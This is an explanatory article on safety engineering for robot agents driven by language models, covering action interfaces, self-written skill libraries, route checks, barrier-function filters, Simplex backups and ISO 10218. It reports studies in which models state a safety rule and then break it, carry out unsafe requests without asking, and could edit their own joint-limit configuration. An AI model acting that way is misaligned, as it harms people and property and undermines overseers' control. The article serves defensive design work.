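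These models are from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have had similar trouble. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) reports that, when instructed to reason about safety, GPT-5.2 safely completed 45.3% of IS-Bench tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview safely completed 46.0%. On another benchmark, *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 completed more tasks than the other planners tested, but in 41% of its runs it completed the task and acted unsafely.

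About three quarters of the risks in IS-Bench concern something the robot has to do *after* a risky step, such as turning off the stove when it has finished cooking. A list of permitted commands can't prevent this kind of harm, because the robot causes it by leaving something out. A shorter list may even make it worse. If a programmer removes every stove command to keep the robot from starting a fire, the robot can't turn off a burner that someone else left on.

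Skills also had mixed effects on safety for agents that use computers instead of robots. In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) bundled tool calls into reusable skills. With these skills, GPT-5.1's share of safe runs rose from 10% to 70% on tasks with unclear instructions but fell from 70% to 10% on tasks where following the instructions too literally was unsafe. An agent that accepts manipulated instructions can also do harm using only permitted commands.

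### Limits on speed, force and space

An agent with direct control has no list of named actions for engineers to review, but they can set numerical limits on its movements. They can require the gripper to stay inside a box, move below a certain speed and press with less than a certain force. These limits restrict the agent's physical effects whatever it intends. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so halving the maximum speed cuts the maximum energy of a collision to a quarter. The limits also apply to accidents and to movements that nobody thought of in advance, which a list of approved skills doesn't cover.

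A numerical limit can be safe when the robot holds one object and dangerous when it holds another. Suppose the robot may press with at most 10 newtons. If it presses with a fingertip that touches one square centimetre, the pressure is 0.1 megapascals. If it holds a knife whose point touches a tenth of a square millimetre, the same force produces 100 megapascals, a thousand times as much. A lower force limit would make the knife safer but might leave the robot too weak to open a drawer. Similarly, if a limit on where the robot may move applies to the gripper's position, the blade of a 20-centimetre knife can extend well beyond the boundary.

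When a hazard stays in one place, a boundary can sometimes replace a rule based on concepts. If the gripper and anything it holds may never enter the space above the stove, the robot can't set a towel on a burner. But it can't put a pan there either, even when the stove is cold. A rule that allows the pan and forbids the towel has to use concepts again, because the software must distinguish between the two and know the burner's temperature.

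Zhu and colleagues found many harmful movements that could stay within ordinary limits on force, speed and distance. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Across 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a real arm, the harm rates of six current models ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%, including near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The models could choose individual movements or ready-made skills, so the results don't show that one kind of interface is safer than the other.

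Direct control can still cause harm when the agent understands the task, such as by driving the arm into a table. In their interrupted tests on real robots, Zhang and colleagues had the impression that Astra understood the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely. Numeric limits address unsafe movements, but they would have little effect on an agent that moves gently and precisely after misunderstanding the task.

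### Free parameters and general code

So far, the robot has had 20 named places. Many real interfaces accept coordinates instead, which replaces a choice from a list with two numbers and adds no new command. If `place(object, x, y)` can put an object anywhere on a table measuring 1 metre by 50 centimetres, in steps of 1 centimetre, there are 5,000 positions and 100,000 possible placements. The number of workable five-step sequences rises from 3.2 million to 200 billion. The robot could also arrange small objects into the symbol that it had no command to draw.

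The length of a command list is therefore a poor measure of how restrictive it is. The harness in the first Astra tests had a single motion command, `move_eef`, which allows far more than the 420 calls in the example. A command such as `execute(instruction)`, which sends a sentence to a VLA policy, allows whatever that policy has learned to do. To judge such an interface, a reviewer has to check the range of each argument and the program that receives it.

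Letting the agent write general code removes most of the remaining limit. Sun and Zhang gave each model access to a camera, the robot arm's control functions, the computer's files and a shell for running commands on the computer. The models could write programs that combined all of these, and function calls that were harmless individually could cause harm together. In some tasks, the user meant no harm but overlooked a danger, for example by asking the robot to wipe a power strip when the cloth was wet.

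Astra reached an unsafe state in 12 of these 17 tasks (71%) at low reasoning effort and in 16 (94%) at high effort. With so few tasks, the difference is uncertain, but it fits the simple explanation that a more capable agent finishes more of what it starts. None of the three models declined a task or asked for confirmation first. On the real arm, Astra also followed requests to wipe a bare memory module with a wet tissue and to carry a cup of water over one.

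An agent with access to files may also be able to change its own limits. In this setup, a configuration file sets the joint limits, speed caps and gripper range. One test case checks whether the agent changes a joint's rotation limit from 320 to 40 degrees. Sun and Zhang count the change as a failure even if the arm never moves, because every later session would use the new value. This change makes the arm less useful, but an agent with the same access could also raise a limit, so the limits are dependable only if the agent has no permission to edit them.

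### Skills that the agent writes itself

Some agents can also add to the commands they are given. In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent starts with a set of functions for perception, planning and control. It writes robot programs and saves useful parts of them for later tasks. After each run, it can inspect the inputs, outputs and images for every function call, find the cause of a failure and repair the program.

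In one simulated task, the robot detected a radio on a table but couldn't drive up to it. According to the log, the path planner rejected the planned stopping points because they were too close to the table's edge. The agent wrote a routine that tries to approach from several directions, which became a skill called Multi-Angle Approach. The library stores each skill as a short text that describes the failure, when the remedy applies and how it works, sometimes with example code.

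Before a skill enters the library, another agent has to repeat its success on the original task, and a coordinating agent checks that it uses only permitted functions. Neither check specifically tests for harm. The system doesn't repeat the checks as the library grows, so a skill that was sound in one task may be misleading in another.

Reusing skills from earlier work can greatly increase what an agent can do. On unfamiliar tasks with many steps, programs written with a library from 90 earlier tasks succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 4% for an earlier coding agent without that library. On a real robot, skills from simulation raised success at lifting a soda can from 13 to 19 of 20 trials and at moving a drawer from 0 to 11 of 20. With these skills, the robot's agent also needed only about a quarter as much text processing to write its drawer program.

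As in Code as Policies, a new skill can't add a sensor or a movement that the original functions don't provide. Lu, Wu and colleagues note that when a task needs a missing sensor or movement, the agent has to find a poor substitute or ask a person to extend the functions. But a new skill can let the agent routinely carry out a long sequence of commands that it would rarely have found otherwise.

A stronger model can also find new uses for the same functions. In one simulated task, the robot had to put an upright book under a shelf, but the gap was too low for a gripper holding the book upright. Claude Opus 4.6 carried the book above the cabinet, got stuck and never succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 knocked the book over without grasping it and pushed it under the shelf, which worked in 68% of 50 test scenes. GPT-6 Astra rolled the book flat, dropped it and then pushed it, which worked 22% of the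 time.

Knocking over a book is probably fine, but knocking over a vase could break it. Someone who approved the functions after watching Opus 4.6 would have seen only grasping and carrying. A team that installs a stronger model therefore needs to test the interface again, even if no command has changed.

One way to regain some control is to freeze the library before the robot is put to work. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Astra studied demonstrations and wrote advice, helper programs and recovery procedures for each task. The team froze this package before the test and gave the same version to every new session. A frozen library can still be useful. In another study in the same survey, average success on nine new simulated tasks was 45.2% without earlier programs, 41.5% with unrefined ones and 57.0% with programs improved through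 test runs.

Freezing the skills gives people time to review them and test them for harm, and ensures that the robot uses the reviewed version. But reviewers have to read programs and advice instead of 420 short calls, and the agent can still combine the approved skills in untested ways.

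## Where should a safety rule be enforced?

Suppose the person who wants the mug beside the wine bottle adds, "but don't touch the bottle." A programmer can put this rule in at least five places, from the model's prompt down to the hardware that stops the motors. Software can define touching the bottle with a distance, which it can't do for harm that depends on meaning, such as a towel on a hot stove.

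| Where the rule sits | What it has to go on | When it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The request, the images and the conversation so far | When the model chooses a command, every 18 seconds on average for GPT-6 Astra in RoboMME | Whatever the model overlooks or fails to act on |
| Skill's preconditions | Facts that a programmer chose, such as the width of the gap beside the bottle | Before a skill starts | The path of the arm, and changes during the skill |
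| Check on the planned route | Estimated positions of the bottle, the gripper and the held object | Before each stretch of movement | Objects that the cameras didn't find, and sudden events |
| Filter on each movement | The distance to the bottle and the commanded speed | 20 times a second in one system | A better way around the bottle |
| Safety-rated controller or stop | Joint positions, speeds, forces and stop signals | All the time, whatever the other software is doing | Which object is the bottle |

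### A rule that the model repeats and then breaks

*SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared safety rules in the prompt with checks outside the model. It used SafeLIBERO, 32 simulated tasks in which an arm has to move an object without touching an obstacle, such as putting orange juice in a basket without hitting a wine bottle. In half of the tasks the obstacle stands next to the object, and in the other half it blocks the natural path. Each version of the agent ran 320 episodes, with ten random seeds per task. The simulator counted a collision if the obstacle moved by more than 1 millimetre.

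The prompt told Astra not to touch the obstacle in all three versions:

| Version | Task completed | Obstacle untouched | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra alone | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| With stored skills and a trained policy | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| With the same skills and policy, plus outside checks | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

The middle column makes an agent that fails early look safer than it is, because an arm that never gets near the bottle can't knock it over. But the pattern also appears among completed tasks. Astra alone left the obstacle untouched in 99 of the 110 episodes it completed, compared with 60 of the 160 it completed with skills.

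Astra identified the bottle and mentioned the rule in its reasoning, then sent the gripper along the shortest path, through the bottle. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the stored skills, which the agent had collected in scenes without obstacles, so the movements did not account for them. When a stored skill matched the next step, Astra replayed it instead of working out a movement that fitted the rule. The rule was more likely to affect the result when no skill matched and Astra had to plan the movement itself.

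The results from both halves of the test fit this explanation. Stored skills mostly covered movements close to the target, and when the obstacle stood there, only 19 of 91 completed episodes were free of collisions. Skills rarely covered carrying the object across the table, and when the obstacle stood on that path, 41 of 69 completed episodes were free of collisions.

But this version added both the stored skills and a frozen VLA policy, and that policy had no training in avoiding obstacles either. Running the agent with each addition separately would show how much harm the skills did. It would also be useful to test skills recorded around obstacles. The result also depends on the model. With GPT-5.5, adding skills raised the share of episodes that were both complete and clean from 22.2% to 31.3%.

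The length of the conversation may also matter. An episode can run to hundreds of steps, so tens of thousands of tokens may separate the rule from the latest image by the time the gripper nears the bottle. Other research has found that models use such distant text less reliably. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether repeating the rule just before each movement would help, though this would be easy to try.

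### Conditions checked before a skill starts

A precondition lets software, rather than the model proposing an action, decide whether the action is allowed. For example, the software could reject `place(mug, shelf, beside=bottle)` if the gap is too narrow for the mug and the fingers holding it.

But the software checks the gap only once, so it misses a bottle that someone pushes into the gap two seconds later. The condition also doesn't cover the arm's path, so the forearm may still sweep the bottle off the shelf.

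A second model can judge conditions that nobody has written code to check. In LEASH, the safety system from Zhu and colleagues, a model reviews the task before planning, then each proposed action, and also particular operations within a skill, such as opening the gripper or pouring. The last of these three checks, or gates, can catch a danger that arises after a long skill has started. At each gate, a model receives the current images and a written safety policy and returns a score between 0 and 1. The robot may proceed only if the score exceeds a threshold.

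In an early trial with GPT-6 Luna, a general model, each gate review took about 20 seconds and a task needed at least ten, which added over three minutes of waiting. Zhu and colleagues therefore switched to a faster model that gives only a score or a choice. With the gates in place, four of the six planners caused no harm in the 13 tasks on a real robot arm.

These gates are useful for hazards such as a phone above a bowl of water, where a collision-free path can still lead to a bad result. For geometric checks, such as whether the forearm will clear the bottle by 2 centimetres, software that calculates the distance can be more accurate than a model that estimates it from images.

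### Rules about order and time

Some rules apply to a whole sequence of actions, and software can represent them exactly in *temporal logic*. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a design with two loops. In the slow loop, which runs about once a second, a language model translates an instruction into *signal temporal logic*, a notation for conditions on measured quantities over time. The fast loop corrects individual movements.

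If $d(t)$ is the distance between gripper and bottle at time $t$, the rule might read

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,\big(d(t) \ge 0.12\ \text{m}\big),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $T$ is the length of the plan. Software can also calculate by how much a plan keeps or breaks the rule:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T}\big(d(t) - 0.12\ \text{m}\big).$$

If the planned distances are 30, 18, 14 and 21 centimetres, then $\rho$ is 2 centimetres and the plan passes. If $\rho$ were −3 centimetres, the planner could use that value to determine how far to shift the route.

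The same notation can require something to happen. With $\mathbf{F}$ for "at some moment", the formula

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{burner on} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,600]}\ \text{burner off}\big)$$

requires every burner to go off within 600 seconds of being on, so the software can reject a plan that leaves the stove on.

The check depends on a correct translation and accurate measurements. If the language model ties the rule to the vinegar bottle instead of the wine, the software will protect the vinegar, and the arm can still knock over the wine. The second formula also needs a reliable signal for whether the burner is on.

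### Checking the route and the contact

SafeHarness, the system behind the third row of the results, moves the bottle rule out of the conversation and into a program. Each time the robot has to reach for something or carry it somewhere, it goes through these steps:

1. An image model outlines the target and the obstacle, and software stores a box around each.
2. Astra proposes a route as a series of waypoints that ends just above the target.
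3. The program rejects the route if the gripper would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle, or less than 5 centimetres above it. If the gripper is holding something, the held object counts too. After a rejection, Astra has to propose another route.
4. Once a route passes, the arm moves, and the program applies the same check to each stretch of movement. If the gripper stalls more than 3 centimetres short of a waypoint, Astra plans again from there.
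5. Before the robot grips or releases anything, software tests whether the gripper would come within 2 centimetres of the obstacle. If so, it approaches from the side farthest away. If no side has enough room, the gripper turns so that its fingers open alongside the obstacle instead of towards it, and it lowers the held object straight down.

Gripping and releasing need their own rule because the target determines where they happen. If the mug must be placed 5 centimetres from the bottle, a blanket ban on coming within 12 centimetres of it would make the task impossible.

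Xu and colleagues also tested the two checks separately. With neither check, Astra completed 18.8% of the episodes without a collision. The contact check alone raised this to 39.4%, the route check alone to 64.4% and both together to 78.1%. The route check probably helped more because Astra's usual grip often avoided neighbouring objects anyway, whereas a straight path across the table does not go around a bottle.

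The team used GPT-5.5 instead of Astra for the tests on a real arm. In 40 trials with two obstacles each, the checks raised task completion from 27.5% to 65.0% and collision avoidance from 45.0% to 82.5%. Seven trials with the checks still had a collision.

Each simulated scene had a single obstacle, which was specified in the task. In a real kitchen, "don't touch the bottle" comes with many unstated rules about glasses, cables and people's hands, and some of these things move. Under the 1-millimetre criterion, a light nudge also counts the same as a smashed bottle. Within those limits, the comparison between the second and third versions is a good one, because they had the same model, skills and policy and differed only in their checks.

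### A speed limit that shrinks near the bottle

A route check tests a plan, so it can miss a bottle that moves after the plan has passed. A *control barrier function* limits the movement itself, using the current distance to the bottle. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) equates safety with invariance, meaning that a system that starts in a safe state always stays in one.

For the bottle, let $d$ be its distance from the gripper and keep SafeHarness's margin of 12 centimetres. Define

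$$h = d - 0.12\ \text{m},$$

so that the gripper is safe as long as $h \ge 0$. The barrier condition limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -a\,h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $a$ is a positive constant. If the gripper heads straight for a stationary bottle at speed $v$, the distance shrinks at that speed, so $\dot h = -v$. Substituting this gives

$$v \le a\,(d - 0.12\ \text{m}).$$

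With $a = 2$ per second, the gripper may approach at up to 0.36 metres per second from 30 centimetres away, but at only 0.06 metres per second from 15 centimetres. At 12 centimetres the limit is zero. A gripper that always moves at the limit follows $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-at}$. It takes about 0.9 seconds to get from 30 centimetres to 15, then keeps slowing and never crosses the margin.

A larger $a$ lets the arm move fast for longer, but it has to brake harder. The deceleration along this curve is $a v$, which is 0.72 metres per second squared at the start of the example. With $a = 10$, the speed limit at 30 centimetres would be 1.8 metres per second and the required deceleration 18 metres per second squared, nearly twice the acceleration of gravity. The engineer has to choose an $a$ for which the arm's brakes and motors can deliver the required deceleration.

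The software also has to repeat the calculation often. Suppose it lets the gripper approach the bottle at 0.36 metres a second from 30 centimetres away and checks again only after 0.8 seconds. By then the gripper has moved 28.8 centimetres and is 1.2 centimetres from the bottle. At 20 checks a second, the gripper moves only 1.8 centimetres before the software lowers the limit. A large language model is far too slow for this. Zhu and colleagues cite a test by NVIDIA in which one call to Astra took about 285 times as long as one to the trained policy π0.5.

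### Why a filter can't find the way around

A safety filter applies this condition by changing a command as little as possible. If the policy wants the movement $u_{\text{policy}}$, the filter computes

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -a\,h.$$

Suppose the gripper is 15 centimetres from the bottle and the policy commands 0.30 metres a second towards it and 0.30 sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the bottle to 0.06 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the gripper slides around the bottle. If the policy instead commands a movement straight towards the bottle, the nearest permitted movement is a slower one in the same direction. The gripper slows to a stop 12 centimetres from the bottle, still holding the mug, with the shelf on the far side. The filter has prevented the collision but does not find a way around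 the bottle.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built such a filter for trained policies and called it AEGIS. Their team also created SafeLIBERO. AEGIS works as follows:

1. Before the movement, a vision-language model names the one object most likely to be in the way.
2. An object detector finds it in the image, and two depth cameras supply points on its surface.
3. Software fits the smallest ellipsoid around those points. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper.
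4. During the movement, the filter calculates the distance between the two ellipsoids and corrects any command that would break the barrier condition.

The correction takes 0.356 milliseconds, so the arm can keep running at 20 steps a second. The slow model identifies which object matters, and a short calculation enforces the rule.

With its full range of movement, π0.5 alone avoided the obstacle in 17.1% of 1,600 simulated episodes. Adding AEGIS raised this to 68.9%. Task completion also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because an obstacle that the arm knocks over can hide the target. But completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3% on the longest tasks. Those tasks have two goals, so the filter often has to intervene twice, and the policy has to recover each time.

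Hu and colleagues observed that recovery can fail when the filter pushes the gripper into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as higher above the table. The policy behaves erratically there because it was trained by imitation learning, which handles unfamiliar positions poorly.

They also prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle, provided that the software has identified the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. Collisions still occurred in almost a third of the episodes. This doesn't contradict the proof, because its assumptions often failed. The model sometimes named the wrong object, or the detector misplaced it. The software also discards the outermost 20% of the measured points to remove noise, which can make a bottle look smaller than it is. The filter only prevents collisions with the gripper, so the elbow can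 still hit things. The gripper's ellipsoid also has a fixed size, so it doesn't grow when the robot picks up a long spoon.

SafeHarness scored higher than AEGIS on the same tasks, with 91.9% avoidance and 81.2% completion. But its episodes could last up to 900 steps, while AEGIS had 300 for most tasks and 550 for the longest, so the extra time may explain part of its lead in completion. A route check like SafeHarness's can send the arm around the bottle, while a filter like AEGIS can react when someone nudges the bottle towards the arm. Xu and colleagues compared their checks with AEGIS but didn't combine them with a filter.

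*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a later method that applies the constraint while the policy is still generating its movement, so that the policy doesn't first settle on a movement that would cause a collision. Across the eight scenes in which the robot moves grocery items and similar objects, collision avoidance averaged 84%, compared with 75% for AEGIS. Avoidance improved in four scenes but got worse in the other four, in one case falling from 94% to 64%. The runs also took about 50% more steps.

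### Training the rule into the policy

If filters push policies into unfamiliar positions, more training on safe detours might help. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea. Its benchmark has 75 simulated tasks in five groups: gripping objects at a safe place, working near people, avoiding clutter on a table, avoiding hands that hold objects, and refusing dangerous instructions. To produce the 19,664 training demonstrations, a person marked a few key positions for each task, and a motion planner computed many collision-free paths through them.

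For the most difficult tasks with hand-held objects, the team trained π0.5 on either 50 or 500 demonstrations per task:

| Controller | Task completed without a violation | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 50 demonstrations per task | 48.9% | 12.7% |
| π0.5, 500 demonstrations per task | 51.3% | 10.0% |
| Motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene | 87.0% | 0.0% |

Training on ten times as much data reduced the collision rate by less than 3 percentage points. With five tasks, ten trials per task and three training seeds, that would be roughly 15 collisions instead of 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The planner's perfect record shows that the scenes allow safe solutions, but the planner had the exact position of every object. The policy had to work from images, so the gap between the two combines errors in perception and planning.

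Most of the policy's failures involved no collision. The arm hesitated or swung back and forth until time ran out, or it picked up a similar-looking object instead of the target. In the separate cluttered-table tests, rearranging the objects raised the collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%, so the policy's learned avoidance depended partly on the layout.

A policy can also complete more tasks than another without being safer. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), the older OpenVLA completed 69.4% of the tasks and stayed safe in 77.4% of its runs. π0 completed 93.9% and stayed safe in 77.5%, while GR00T-N1.7 completed 94.2% and stayed safe in only 72.0%.

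### A trusted controller in reserve

Aircraft engineers have long faced a similar problem with controllers that perform well but are too complex to verify, and they often address it with the *Simplex architecture*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on critical systems. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple controller that can keep the system safe, and a monitor that switches between them. This limits when a learned controller may act, but as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't verify that controller.

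The simple controller for an arm could just brake and hold its position. The monitor has to hand over while braking still works. If the gripper moves at 0.5 metres a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs

$$\frac{0.5^2}{2 \times 1} = 0.125\ \text{m}$$

to stop. If the monitor reacts within 0.05 seconds, the gripper travels another 2.5 centimetres first. To stay 12 centimetres from the bottle, the monitor must therefore switch at 27 centimetres or earlier. If it waits until 20 centimetres, the gripper comes to rest only 5 centimetres away.

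*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its simple backup controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) combines this kind of backup with barrier functions on an F-16 fighter. The software calculates the set of states from which the aircraft can still return to level flight without breaking a safety limit, and adjusts the pilot's commands near the edge of that set. This requires a model of how the aircraft moves and a formula for what counts as safe.

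A backup action can be harder to choose for a robot than for an aircraft, because a walking humanoid can't just freeze, and even a fixed arm shouldn't stop while it's holding a hot pan over someone's hand.

Handing control back is another problem, because in the traditional design the simple controller keeps control forever once it has taken over. A household robot built this way would stop for good after its first near miss. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control to the learned controller when it is safe, and retrains that controller on the situations that triggered the switch. The paper tests this on a small ground vehicle and a controller for an artificial pancreas. An agent like Astra would also need to be told why the switch happened, or it might send the same command again.

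### What a safety-rated controller has to do

The route check, the temporal-logic check and the filter all fail if the cameras don't find the bottle. Suppose the cameras miss it in 5% of scenes, and each check misses 1% of collisions in the other scenes. With one check, about 5.95% of collisions get through. Adding a second check lowers this only to 5.01%, even if the two checks' errors are independent whenever the cameras find the bottle. A second check helps much more if it doesn't depend on the same cameras.

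In factories, the robot's safety-rated controls perform that last check. They have to meet both parts of ISO 10218:2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the complete installation with its gripper, workpieces and guards. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) says that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20. She works for the manufacturer Universal Robots and has long helped write the standards.

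A *performance level*, abbreviated PL, states how reliable such a function has to be. PL d corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and PL c to less than three. The old edition generally required PL d for all safety-related controls. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Part 2 now suggests a level for each function:

| Safety function | Required result | Default level |
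|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous machine functions stop | PL c |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that a protective device guards against stop | PL d |
| Reduced speed | The robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second | PL d |

All three are mandatory, although a designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. Part 1 also sets lower requirements for a class of very weak robots. Part 2 limits the pressure and force of robots that share space with people. The new edition also requires a normal stop, which ends work without, for example, dropping the load.

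These functions can contain an arm that moves wildly, as Astra's did in the RoboProbe tests when its commands damaged hardware. They protect the wine bottle less well, because the gripper can still push it off the shelf at the reduced speed. If a person takes one second to reach the emergency stop, the gripper travels up to 25 centimetres. An engineer could use the robot's motion limits to block the space around the bottle, but if someone moves the bottle, the controller will keep blocking the old location instead of the new one.

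The new edition of Part 1 also contains sections on setting the parameters of safety functions and on cybersecurity, and both matter if an agent can edit files on the robot's computer. In September 2026, the EU listed both parts as harmonised standards, so manufacturers who follow them can presume that their robots meet the Machinery Directive safety requirements that the standards cover. ISO restricts the series to workplaces that are closed to the public and where only working adults are near the robot, so it doesn't cover a robot that puts mugs on a shelf in someone's home.
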